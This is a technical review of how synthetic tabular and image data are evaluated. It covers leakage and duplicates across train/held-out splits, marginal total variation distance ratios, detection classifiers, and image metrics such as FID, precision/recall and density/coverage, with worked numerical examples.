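G should not be required to contain no training rows, because real test data can contain them too. Nnona found that 0.11% of the real test rows in Adult, about 7 of 6,513, are exact duplicates of training rows. A generator that matched the real distribution perfectly would repeat training rows at about the same rate, so we should expect about 55 matches among 50,000 generated rows, and zero would be a departure from the real data. Zero matches in a small sample is only weak evidence of such a departure, since a perfect generator would produce no match in 1,000 rows about a third of the time.

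The match rate also depends on which columns are compared. Adult includes a survey weight that is nearly unique to each row. When Nnona ignored that column, between 8% and 16% of the rows in 300-row tables from CoRTeC and AIM matched a real row. Nnona attributes these matches to coincidence. Platzer and Reutterer add that deleting exact matches from G before release can itself harm privacy. If a common combination of values is missing from a very large G, a reader can infer that a real person in T has it.

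Image collections have a different problem, because the same picture can enter twice. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that about 800 of the 10,000 test images are near-duplicates of training images. The researchers found them by checking each test image's ten nearest training images under two similarity measures. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) puts the share as high as 10% for CIFAR-100, a sister dataset, and offers a cleaned test set called ciFAIR. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) still found many near-duplicates in ciFAIR, possibly because its makers had checked only the single nearest neighbour. The 2022 paper instead used CIFAR10.1, a newer test set whose makers checked ten neighbours.

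Near-duplicates that remain across the split weaken a copying test. If 8% of H has near-twins in T, a model that outputs near-copies of T 8% of the time looks no closer to T than H does. Removing these near-twins from H alone creates the opposite error when the real source does produce repeats, because a model that doesn't copy will then look too close to T. It is better to remove repeated entries of the same photograph or person from the whole collection before splitting it at random. Records of two different people should both stay, even if every value matches.

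A test that compares nearest and second-nearest neighbours can also miss copying when T contains duplicates, so Falkiewicz and colleagues removed near-duplicates from T before running one. Their test flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images.

### People, dates and pretrained networks

A hospital table may hold ten visits by one patient. If the evaluator splits it row by row, some visits land in the training set T and others in the held-out set H, so H contains people the model has already seen. Records in H then lie unusually close to T, and a generated row that reveals a patient looks normal by comparison. Splitting by patient avoids this. Repeated rows also affect differential privacy, where the parameter ε measures the protection of a single row and smaller values mean stronger protection. Nnona points out that if a person can contribute ten rows, the ε that applies to the person is ten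 times as large.

The dates of the records also matter. Suppose T holds admissions from 2020 to 2023 and H those from 2024. If treatments changed in between, even a model that copies nothing will resemble T more than H because it learned the older practice, and the reference value will mix sampling noise with real change. A random split within the same years is therefore better for detecting copying, while the later year is better for testing whether the generated data will stay useful. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so evaluators should assign each clip entirely to T or H.

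The pretrained network that supplies the features may also have been trained on T. Inception, for example, was trained on ImageNet photographs, which also serve as T for many image generators. Such networks can fit their training photographs almost perfectly, so Inception may represent photographs in T differently from those in H, regardless of the generator. A sensible check is to repeat the comparison with features from a network trained on neither set.

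The generator may contain a model whose pretraining data included records from H. Nnona asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial language model, to write Adult rows from the column names alone. About 70% of the rows it wrote were verbatim copies from the public file, nearly all from its opening rows. Three generated tables of 300 rows each contained exact matches to five of the records in Nnona's membership test, three from T and two from H, so H was not held out for that model.

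### Distances to T and H during training

Marion and Wu followed diffusion models as they went from producing new images to copying training images. They trained on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and used a fixed set of 5,120 test images as H. They kept T small because a model with many training images takes impractically long to start copying. They also varied the size of the model from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the number of images per training step, and the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model.

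They recorded four quantities as training went on:

- the loss, which is the model's error when it removes noise from real images, on T and on H;
- FID against T and against H, with as many generated images as the real set contained;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance against T and against H, which projects image features onto many lines and averages the gaps between the sorted values, using 2,000 generated images;
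- a memorisation score, the share of generated images whose cosine similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 in a network built to detect copies.

Marion and Wu predicted that the two losses would fall together until copying began and then separate, and that the two distances would follow the same pattern. The losses behaved as predicted, but the distances to T and H differed little or not at all at any stage, even while the output changed from new images to copies. Both distances also fell, rose and fell again. Marion and Wu could not explain the rise and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

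A rising FID is therefore an unreliable sign of copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes a model, trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, whose FID began to rise when copying started. In Marion and Wu's main example, however, which had 2,048 training images, FID rose while the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one.

Larger training sets delayed copying, slowed it once it had begun, and improved the best distance reached before it began. Larger models started copying sooner but reached better distances before they did. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best distance.

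### Why the two distances stay close

Marion and Wu explain the missing gap by the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For any distance D that obeys it,

|D(G, T) − D(G, H)| ≤ D(T, H)

T and H come from the same source and lie close together, so a generator that is far from both is about equally far from each. Similarly, if two villages are 2 km apart, their distances from a city 20 km away can differ by at most 2 km.

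A model that only copies T has distance 0 to T, and its distance to H equals the distance between T and H. This is the largest gap the triangle inequality allows. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Gulrajani and colleagues, the replay of T had an FID of 0.51 against T and 5.63 against H. That gap is small compared with the change in FID over a training run, since FID often starts in the hundreds.

The inequality alone does not guarantee that the distances are nearly equal. It applies to the square root of FID, which in the same comparison was about 2.4 between T and H and 6.2 between the GAN and each of them (an FID of 38.6). Given the GAN's distance from T, the inequality is consistent with an FID against H anywhere from about 15 to 74. The two values matched because the GAN's faults, such as blur or missing subjects, were unrelated to which photographs were in T.

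This probably explains Marion and Wu's result too. A model that copies some of the time and makes ordinary errors the rest of the time remains at some distance from both sets, and the errors hide the copying. A distance between distributions clearly reveals copying only when G is closer to T than H is, as the replay was.

The loss on H does better because it scores the model on each held-out image instead of comparing two sets of images, but it is a poor guide to how images look. Marion and Wu note that guidance, a standard technique that pushes the output harder towards the requested subject, improves appearance but lowers the likelihood. Researchers therefore usually judge image quality by FID. A falling FID and a growing gap between the two losses would suggest that the model's images are improving while it starts to memorise.

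### What withholding data costs

The model cannot learn from records in H. Platzer and Reutterer hold out half of each table, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* holds out 25,000 of 50,000 images. Marion and Wu's results suggest that training on less data matters, since models with less data had worse distances and copied sooner.

A small held-out split H leaves more data for training but may not be enough to support a conclusion. Nnona built a check that compares outcome rates in groups of real and generated people. It returns a result only if a real held-out sample passes and the same sample with shuffled outcomes fails. On a health survey with 750 held-out people, the real sample failed, so the check could not be used to evaluate the generator. The check also uses the held-out people's records without added noise, so Nnona advises institutions to keep the result private.

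Many developers test a model on a split and then retrain it on all the data before release. The released model is a new model whose T includes the old H. If the number of training steps stays the same, the larger T probably makes copying less likely, but nobody can repeat the original test to confirm it. Majhi and Bagchi had this problem with three models trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and had to use the official test set instead. Developers can avoid the problem by releasing the model they tested or by collecting new records from the same source.

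For models trained on much of the public web, a clean H may not exist. Stable Diffusion has no random split, so Majhi and Bagchi used training images that the model had not memorised as a stand-in for H. To test this stand-in, they generated images from ordinary captions, where they expected no preference for the memorised images. Three statistics showed no preference, but a fourth, the data-copying statistic of Meehan and colleagues, showed one. Majhi and Bagchi therefore treat the match between the memorised and non-memorised images as an assumption.

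## How far can marginal distributions measure fit?

Distributional fit is easiest to measure in tables, because their columns already have a meaning. An evaluator can compare how often each value occurs in the generated sample (G) and in real data, without needing a feature space. A marginal distribution is the distribution of one column, or of a few columns together, ignoring the rest of the table. Marginal fidelity is how closely the marginals of G match those of the real data. It is easy to compute and explain, but a generator can match the marginals of every column and every pair of columns and still produce impossible rows.

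### Calculating the measure

Platzer and Reutterer compare G with the training set (T) and use the held-out set (H) as a reference. The calculation has five steps.

1. Turn every column into at most c categories. Cut numbers and dates into ranges that each hold about the same number of training records, merge the rarest values of a long categorical column into one group, and count "missing" as a category. Take the cut points and groups from T alone and apply them unchanged to G and H.
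2. For each combination v of k columns, find the share of rows f(i) that has each combination of values i.
3. Calculate the total variation distance (TVD) between the shares in T and the shares in G.
4. Average the TVDs over every way of choosing k columns from the table's m columns.
5. Repeat with H in place of G, and divide G's average by H's.

In symbols, with C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k columns from m:

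TVDᵥ(T, G) = ½ Σᵢ |f_T(i) − f_G(i)|

Fₖ(T, G) = (1/C(m, k)) Σᵥ TVDᵥ(T, G)

ratio = Fₖ(T, G) / Fₖ(T, H)

Suppose T, H and G each have 1,000 people and two columns, age and smoking. A TVD of 0.09 means that moving 9% of G's rows into other cells would make G identical to the table it is compared with.

| Group | T | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, smoker | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| Under 50, non-smoker | 400 | 390 | 430 |
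| 50 or over, smoker | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 50 or over, non-smoker | 300 | 320 | 260 |

People under 50 make up 60% of T and 58% of both H and G, so the TVD for age is 0.02 for both. Smokers make up 30% of T, 29% of H and 31% of G, so the TVD for smoking is 0.01 for both. F₁ is therefore 0.015 for both H and G, and the ratio is 1.

For the pair of columns, H differs from T by 10, 10, 0 and 20 people, so its distance from T is half of 40/1,000, or 0.02. G differs by 50, 30, 60 and 40 people, so its distance is 0.09, which is 4.5 times H's. Younger people are more likely to smoke than older people in T (33% against 25%) but less likely in G (26% against 38%), a difference that the single columns did not show.

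### Reading the ratio

The target ratio is 1, the value for a fresh real sample. A ratio above 1 means the generator has lost or distorted something in T's marginals. A ratio below 1 can come from copying, but also from a large G or a final adjustment to T's totals.

The ratio also depends on the amount of data. Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data*, released 745,380 artificial records based on patients of a large German hospital, and published the number of patients in each of eleven age bands. The TVD between real and generated ages, calculated from these counts, is 3.5%, largely because patients in their forties make up 15.3% of the real records and 12.5% of the generated ones. Two real samples of that size would differ by only about 0.2%, so the ratio is close to 20. An error of 3.5% may still not matter to users of the data. In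 the Adult census table, two real halves differ by 2.7% in age, so an error of that size would be hard to notice. Any fixed error produces a large ratio when there are enough records, so evaluators should report Fₖ alongside the ratio.

### Why the measure stops at three columns

A dataset with 15 columns has 105 pairs of columns, 455 triples, 1,365 combinations of four and 3,003 of five, which a computer could still tabulate. The bigger obstacle is that combining more columns produces more cells, leaving too few rows in each. Platzer and Reutterer allow up to 100 categories for single columns, 10 per column for pairs and 5 per column for triples, which keeps every frequency table to roughly 100 cells.

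Suppose we keep five categories per column, and every row is equally likely to fall in any cell. With about 24,400 rows in each half of Adult, the TVD between the two real halves would be about 0.04 for three columns, 0.20 for five and 0.76 for seven, where the 78,125 cells outnumber the rows. Since a TVD can't exceed 1, at seven columns even a generator that got everything wrong would have a TVD only 1.3 times as large as the one between the real halves. With all 15 columns, the table would have about 30 billion cells, nearly all empty.

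According to *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), researchers have rarely checked combinations of four or five columns because of sparsity and the computation required. When the paper checked them for two generators, the results mostly agreed with those for smaller combinations, although the differences between the generators were too small to settle much. One of its two datasets, Adult, is an easy case. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) found that limiting a prediction model to simple rules with few columns usually reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point on Adult and two other standard tables. A benchmark built on such tables cannot be used to tell whether a generator preserves complicated dependence.

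### Impossible rows that match every pair

A staircase light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, a relationship called exclusive-or. Suppose people flip the switches at random, so that each is up half the time, and a table records both switches and the light. A generator that has not learned this relationship fills all three columns with independent coin flips.

| Switch A | Switch B | Light | Real share | Generated share |
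|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| down | up | on | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| up | down | on | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| up | up | off | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| down | down | on | 0 | 1/8 |
| down | up | off | 0 | 1/8 |
| up | down | off | 0 | 1/8 |
| up | up | on | 0 | 1/8 |

In both versions, each column is split evenly, and the four combinations in each pair of columns have a share of 1/4 each, so F₁ and F₂ are both 0. The position of one switch alone gives no information about the light. For the three columns together, each of the eight shares is wrong by 1/8, so the TVD is ½ × 8 × 1/8 = 0.5. Half of the generated rows show the light in a state that the wiring does not allow.

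Comparing triples detects this case but can miss the same kind of pattern across four columns. If the light depends on whether an odd number of three switches is up, a model that generates independent coin flips matches every triple exactly, but the four-way TVD is 0.5. Averaging also weakens the signal. In the two-switch case, only one of the 455 triples in a 15-column table contains both switches and the light, so the model's error adds about 0.001 to F₃, while the reference value could be around 0.04.

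Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stitching Assumption*, ran this kind of test on tables that include a text column. They sorted the texts into topics, cross-tabulated topic with the other columns, and compared the cross-tabulations using a divergence that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The topic depended on whether an odd number of three yes/no columns were positive. After they shuffled the topics, the divergence averaged 0.0075 over pairs of columns but was 0.554 for the three columns and the topic together.

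Generators that fit marginals have the same weakness as the measure. Tran and colleagues trained several of them under differential privacy (ε = 1) on data whose label followed the odd-or-even rule. Once there were five features, a predictor trained on any generator's output did no better than guessing, even though the researchers allowed marginals wide enough to contain the whole pattern. Differential privacy adds noise to every count, and the number of counts doubles with each extra yes/no feature.

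A generator can therefore rank first on pairwise error even if it reproduces whole rows poorly. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven generators by pairwise error, and PrivSyn came first on all four datasets. PrivSyn draws each column independently and then edits the rows until the pair counts match. *SoK* (2026) conjectures that PrivSyn's rows lack consistency across three or more columns, which one- and two-way measures would not detect.

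Even for a pair of columns, a low score does not show that a generator has kept the relationship between them, because the score also includes errors in each column. Yuan and colleagues found only a weak link between star rating and topic in a set of Amazon reviews. Shuffling the texts among the reviews breaks that link but leaves each column's distribution unchanged. The shuffled table had a divergence of 0.10, lower than the 0.32 to 0.74 of four generators. A shuffled copy is a useful control because, if it scores well, the pair has too little dependence to test.

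### Bins, rare values and averages

Comparing binned marginals misses differences within a bin. In the Adult dataset, the capital gains column is mostly zeros, with a few values as high as 100,000. If more than nine in ten values are zero, splitting the column at its deciles leaves only two bins, "zero" and "above zero", because all the cut points are zero. A generator that produced the right share of zeros would then score perfectly even if it set every other gain to one dollar.

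A change of bins can also reverse a result. Escudié and colleagues measured histogram overlap, where 1 is perfect, on Adult's numerical columns. PrivSyn scored 0.98 for pairs of columns but 0.03 for single columns. They attribute the low single-column score to PrivSyn's internal binning, which turns smooth columns into steps. A pair table contains both of its single columns, so the single-column score could be lower only if the two scores used different bins. Platzer and Reutterer acknowledge that TVD is sensitive to the number of categories, but say their main findings held when they varied that number.

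Many papers, including *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), use the SDMetrics library, which avoids bins for numerical columns. For a single column it takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and for two numerical columns it compares correlation coefficients. nics-dp's *Data Fidelity Assessment*, the documentation of another toolkit, gives the pair score as 1 − |r_G − r_T|/2, where r is the correlation. Correlation only measures linear relationships. If x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and y is always x², the correlation is 0, so a generator that draws x and y independently from their correct marginals gets a perfect score, although the TVD for the pair is 0.44. A "pairwise error" from SDMetrics is therefore not comparable with an F₂.

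A generator can lose rare values with little effect on any average. In Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026), *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, fewer than five of 1,727 patients had a record of obesity, and the generated table had none. That table can't be used to study obesity, yet the loss changes the column's TVD by at most 0.002, well within sampling noise. When Yuan and colleagues compare topics within groups, they leave out groups with fewer than five records and report how much data remains. Readers need that figure to interpret the scores. One generator produced no loans in 5 of 13 business sectors, and its score of 0.363 looked better than the 0.448 of a generator that covered every sector, but the lower score covered only two-thirds of the real loans.

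An average can also hide one badly wrong column. If 14 columns have a TVD of 0.01 and income has a TVD of 0.5, F₁ is 0.043. A generator with a TVD of 0.043 in every column gets the same score, even though its incomes would be usable. Listing the worst columns and pairs next to the average requires no extra computation.

Escudié and colleagues found an example in a million records from German cancer registries. The disease appears in two columns, as a full code and as that code's first three characters. A generator called PGM had an average error of 0.0000 on single columns and 0.0020 on pairs. But in 93% of its records, the short code belonged to a different disease from the full code. Their error is an average over cells, and the table of full against short codes has 60,048 possible cells, so the mistake barely affects the average. The TVD for that table would be at least 0.93, because 93%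 of the generated rows fall in cells where the real data have none.

To catch such errors, Escudié and colleagues add two measures. "Coverage" is the share of real values, or pairs of values, that the generator produces at least once. "Invented" is the share of generated records with a pair that never occurs in the real data. An invented pair is not always a mistake. A dataset might contain no men with breast cancer, although such men exist, and no women with prostate cancer, because there are none. Only someone who knows the subject can tell these cases apart. Counting the unseen pairs in H would at least show how many to expect from real records.

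### An accuracy score with a check for sequences

*Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues, 2025) scores marginal fidelity as a percentage. Its open-source tool comes from MOSTLY AI, a company that also makes a table generator. The tool splits numbers and dates into ten ranges, each holding an equal share of the values in T. The accuracy of a column or pair of columns is 100% minus its TVD, and the overall accuracy is the mean of the single-column average and the pair average. The paper's formula, ½(1 − Σ|f_T − f_G|), must be a misprint, since it would give a perfect match only 50%. MOSTLY AI's *API Reference* has the correct definition, 1 − ½Σ|f_T − f_G|. It also lists an accuracy for triples, which does not count towards the overall score.

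For categorical columns, Sidorenko and colleagues keep the ten most common values, exclude the rest and rescale the shares to add up to 100%. This is more lenient than merging the rare values into one group. Suppose the ten largest towns hold 40% of the people in T but only 5% of those in G, and their sizes relative to one another are the same in both. After rescaling, the column's accuracy is 100%. Merging all other towns into one group would give a TVD of 0.35.

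Tables with several rows per person, such as hospital visits or bank transactions, need a further check. The tool picks two successive rows at random for each person and places them side by side. For every column, it then tabulates the earlier value against the later one and calculates the table's accuracy as it does for any other pair. Sidorenko and colleagues call the average accuracy over columns "coherence", which makes up a third of the overall score for sequential data.

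Suppose half of a clinic's patients have diabetes, and the diagnosis is the same at every visit. A generator that draws each visit's diagnosis independently can match the column's marginal distribution. But real pairs of consecutive visits are half "yes, yes" and half "no, no", while the generated pairs are spread evenly over all four combinations. The total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is 0.5, so the column's coherence is 50%. Coherence compares only neighbouring rows within a single column, so it would not detect a generator's failure to produce a drug that should appear two visits after a diagnosis.

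The tool also reports the accuracy to expect from a held-out sample of the same size, which is the figure to aim for.

### Training a classifier to find generated rows

Evaluators can use a classifier to look for differences in whole rows without tabulating them. They mix real and generated rows, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on rows it did not train on. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random generated row as more likely to be generated than a random real row. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. MOSTLY AI's tool also trains a classifier to separate T from H, which gives the AUC to expect when both samples are real.

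With equal numbers of real and generated rows, the best possible classifier in this test is right (1 + D)/2 of the time, where D is the TVD between the full distributions. In the staircase example D is 0.5, so the best classifier is right 75% of the time. It flags every row with impossible wiring as generated and guesses that the rest are real.

An actual classifier may do worse. One that only adds up a separate weight for each column would have an AUC of 0.5 on the staircase data, because each column has the same distribution in both sets. An AUC near 0.5 therefore means that this particular classifier found no difference. MOSTLY AI's tool converts each row to text and then to a list of numbers from a language model, so its classifier can only use information that the conversion keeps. The AUC can also be misleadingly high. If a generator writes ages with decimals and the real table has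 whole numbers, the AUC will be close to 1 even if the ages are otherwise right, so it helps to check which columns the classifier relied on.

### Training on generated data and testing on real data

Another supplement tests whether G is useful for a particular task. The evaluator trains one predictor on G and another of the same kind on T, then tests both on real held-out records. In the staircase example, the predictor trained on T can learn to predict the light from the switches perfectly, while the one trained on G is right half the time.

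This test can expose failures that comparing marginals misses. Tran and colleagues used it on a table of features describing drawn letters. A model trained on the real data reached 81% accuracy. A model trained on the output of AIM, the generator built on noisy counts, reached 23%. One trained on the output of Tran and colleagues' own generator, which scores whole rows by their closeness to real ones, reached 49%. However, AIM matched single columns, pairs and triples slightly better than their generator did.

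Platzer and Reutterer object that the test checks only one relationship in the table. Its result can depend on which column the evaluator chooses to predict, and an easy task or a weak predictor will make a poor G look good. The evaluator would have missed the wiring error by predicting a column other than the light or the switches. They also point out that the test does not show whether G as a whole represents the real data, which matters when the data owner cannot foresee how people will use G.

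A summary score can also hide poor performance on a rare outcome. Nanevski and colleagues generated hospital records for predicting which patients will fall, which about 1% do. They report a macro F1 of 0.56 for a model trained on the generated records and 0.61 for one trained on the real records, and regard the two as comparable. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for patients who fell and patients who did not. Both models scored 0.99 for patients who did not fall, but for patients who fell, the model trained on real records scored 0.23 and the one trained on generated records scored 0.13. When the model trained on real records predicted a fall, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on generated records. On the 186,346 test records, that works out to roughly 500 false alarms for the first model and 1,700 for the second, which also found fewer of the actual falls.

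## How is fit measured for images and other high-dimensional data?

Unlike the columns of a table, the pixels of an image have no fixed meaning. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and the 5,000th may describe sky in one photograph and a cat's ear in another. A program that took every pixel from a different, randomly chosen photograph would match all the single-pixel marginals but produce coloured noise. Comparing pairs of pixels would detect this failure but would require about 19 billion comparisons, and another program could match the correlation of every pair and still produce only blurry clouds. Evaluators therefore compare images in a feature space, where images with similar content should lie close together.

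### Choosing the feature network

The choice of network affects which generator ranks highest. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared the standard choice, Inception, with human judgement. The study covered 41 generators trained on four image datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether individual images were real or generated. A generator's human error rate is the share of its images that people misjudged, so a higher rate means more realistic images. By this measure, diffusion models ranked first on three datasets and level with other types on the fourth, a set of portraits. FID computed with Inception often ranked generative adversarial networks above diffusion models.

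FID also measures variety, so a model that makes realistic images could rightly get a poor FID if those images were too alike. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement. They then mapped which parts of an image most affected the distance. With Inception, these parts were typically outside the face in portraits and were usually a single object in bedrooms. Inception learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a larger, newer classifier had the same weakness.

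Stein and colleagues compared nine networks and recommended DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Distances in its feature space agreed with human judgments much better than distances in Inception's did. The choice of network mattered more than the distance formula, since two distances ranked the generators almost identically within any one feature space.

Many later evaluations use DINOv2, but which network to use is still an open question. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) again finds that how well scores agree with human judgement depends strongly on the network. A generator may also have been trained on the features used to score it, so some researchers now score it with other networks as well. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* uses three networks for training and three others only for evaluation.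 *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) reports that a generator trained on Inception-like features had a good FID but scored poorly on nearly every metric in two feature spaces not used in its training.

Choosing features is harder for medical images. Nishankar and colleagues tested how well different features separate real brain scans from generated ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Features from a network trained on radiology images reached 0.819, compared with 0.582 for CLIP and 0.555 for Inception. However, they cite a study of sixteen generators in which networks trained on everyday photographs agreed with medical experts better than networks trained on the same radiology collection. Separating real scans from generated ones is a different test from ranking generators as an expert would, so a network that does well on one may do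 badly on the other.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Sajjadi and colleagues measured realism and coverage separately in 2018 with a curve, but, as *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) recounts, practitioners preferred a pair of numbers. Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues supplied one in 2019, and Muhammad Ferjad Naeem and colleagues supplied another in 2020. Both start by drawing a ball around each real item, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. The four scores are then:

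- Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated items that lie in at least one real ball.
- Recall, which measures coverage, uses balls drawn in the same way around the generated items. It is the share of real items that lie in at least one of them.
- Density, which measures realism, counts how many real balls contain each generated item. It adds up these counts and divides by k times the number of generated items.
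- Coverage, as the name of a specific score, is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated item.

Suppose, for example, that the feature space is a line and five real portraits lie at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. With k = 1, the balls around them have radii 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table compares three programs. The first makes perfect portraits of only the sitter at 3. The second makes varied portraits, one of which, at 20, is botched. The third reproduces the real portraits.

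| Score | One person (2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8) | Varied, one botched (0.4, 1.6, 4, 6.5, 20) | Replay (0, 1, 3, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Coverage | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores work as intended on the one-person program. All its portraits lie inside the ball around 3, so precision and density are 1. Only one of the five real balls contains any of them, so coverage is 0.2. Its own balls extend only 0.1 on each side and contain no real portrait, so recall is 0. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, a real model that had collapsed almost completely also got high precision and density.

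The botched portrait shows a weakness in recall and another in density. Its nearest generated neighbour is 13.5 units away, so its ball is large enough to contain the real portrait at 10, which counts towards recall only for that reason. Density is 1.6 even though one of the five generated portraits is useless, because the other four each lie in two of the balls around real portraits.

The scores also depend heavily on k. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 images from a one-step generator with 10,000 real ones in Inception's feature space. As k increased from 1 to 3 to 5, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.78 to 0.87, and coverage rose from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.97.

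Fresh real data provides a reference for these coverage values. Suppose G is as large as the real set and comes from the same distribution. Each successive neighbour of a real item is then equally likely to be real or generated. The item's ball contains no generated items only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. Fresh real photographs would therefore have a coverage of about 0.50 at k = 1, 0.88 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 5. The generator's scores matched these values, so on this measure it did as well as real data. A coverage of 0.50 matches real data at k = 1 but is poor at k = 5, so coverage is hard to interpret without k and the sample sizes.

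### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Ahmed Alaa and colleagues proposed a different construction in 2022. Instead of many small balls they use one large one, in a feature space that a network has learned to make roughly spherical. For each share α between 0 and 1, they find the smallest ball that holds a share α of the real items. P(α) is the share of generated items inside that ball. A perfect generator has P(α) = α throughout, so the score, called integrated alpha-precision, measures the departure from that line:

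alpha-precision = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |P(α) − α| dα

Beta-recall uses the smallest ball that contains a share β of the generated items. For each real item, it takes the nearest generated item inside that ball and checks whether that generated item lies within the real item's k-nearest-neighbour ball. R(β) is the share of real items that pass, and the same integral turns R(β) into a score.

The smallest ball holding two of the real portraits runs from 0 to 1 and contains none of the one-person program's output. The smallest ball holding three runs from 0 to 3 and contains all of it. P(α) therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at α = 0.4, and alpha-precision is 0.48. R(β) is 0.2 for every β, because only the real portrait at 3 has a generated portrait close enough, so beta-recall is 0.32.

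Alpha-precision is meant to measure realism, but it also falls when variety is missing, so even flawless portraits can score 0.48. If all the output lies at about the same distance from the centre, P(α) jumps from 0 to 1 at some value a, and the score is 2a(1 − a), which is never more than 0.5.

### Thirty checks on twelve metrics

Räisä and colleagues argued in their 2025 position paper that all current realism and coverage metrics are flawed. They gathered failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned them into simple tests on artificial data, usually with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in up to 64 dimensions. One test moves a generated bell-shaped cloud of points across an identical real one. Every score should rise from near 0 to 1 when the clouds coincide, then fall back to 0. Other tests remove clusters from the generated data, add an outlier, or change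 the sample size.

The tests give 30 pass-or-fail criteria for each metric. Fourteen check whether the score moves as it should, thirteen whether it comes within 0.05 of the correct value in extreme cases, and three whether it is stable when the sample size or the scale of a column changes. Räisä and colleagues applied the tests to six pairs of metrics, three of which other researchers had designed to fix earlier pairs. The table shows how many criteria each metric passed.

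| Pair | Realism score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Alpha-precision and beta-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

None of the twelve metrics passed more than 18 tests. All twelve failed to tell whole numbers from continuous ones at fine scales, which matters for tables. They also failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, because a large difference in one dimension barely changes the distance between points. Two random rows with 64 standardised columns are about 11.3 units apart, and shifting one column by three standard deviations increases that distance only to about 11.7. Comparing each column's marginal distribution would immediately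 reveal the faulty column, so there is good reason to use marginal comparisons alongside these metrics when evaluating tables.

Another failure was that alpha-precision fell when clusters went missing, as expected from the one-person example. All six coverage scores failed a test in which one broad generated cluster replaced two real ones. Density, whose ideal value is about 1, reached around 200 in some high-dimensional tests.

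Räisä and colleagues mainly advise using these metrics only to compare models, and with care, not to decide whether a model is good. They found that sample size affected every metric, and many of them even at around 10,000 points, so researchers should check whether a choice such as dropping incomplete rows changes their conclusion. They also suggest choosing metrics by the failure that matters most. To find missing or invented clusters, they prefer precision and the probabilistic pair. If the data contain outliers, they advise against precision, recall and symmetric precision. Where several metrics remain suitable, researchers should compute them all and check whether the results agree.

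One objection to these tests is that bell-shaped distributions are very different from photographs. Räisä and colleagues reply that the correct score is known only for artificial data, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to succeed on complicated data. This is convincing for absolute values, since a score that does not reach 1 for two identical distributions cannot be read as a percentage. It is less convincing for rankings, because a metric can fail several of these tests and still rank real generators correctly.

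### Capping and calibrating the scores

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces two scores designed to be interpretable on their own. Clipped Density changes Density in three ways.

1. It shrinks any real ball that is larger than the median ball to the median size, so that a real outlier cannot take in a large part of the space.
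2. It limits each generated item's contribution to 1. In the example with the botched portrait, this step alone lowers Density from 1.6 to 0.8, which is the share of usable portraits.
3. It divides the result by the score that the real items get when measured against one another, and limits the final score to 1.

A generator called RESFLOW, trained on CIFAR-10, had a Density of 2.47, apparently far better than perfect, even though 48,373 of the 50,000 real balls contained none of its images. Each of four balls contained more than 10,000 of them. The four photographs at their centres were unusual, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that appears to have two legs. With smaller balls, the score fell to 0.00.

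Clipped Coverage counts the generated items in each real ball, divides by k, caps the result at 1 and averages over the balls. This raw score does not fall in proportion to the number of bad items. Salvy and colleagues therefore worked out the expected score when a share x of the generated items is useless and the rest come from the real distribution. They invert this relationship to convert any raw score into 1 − x.

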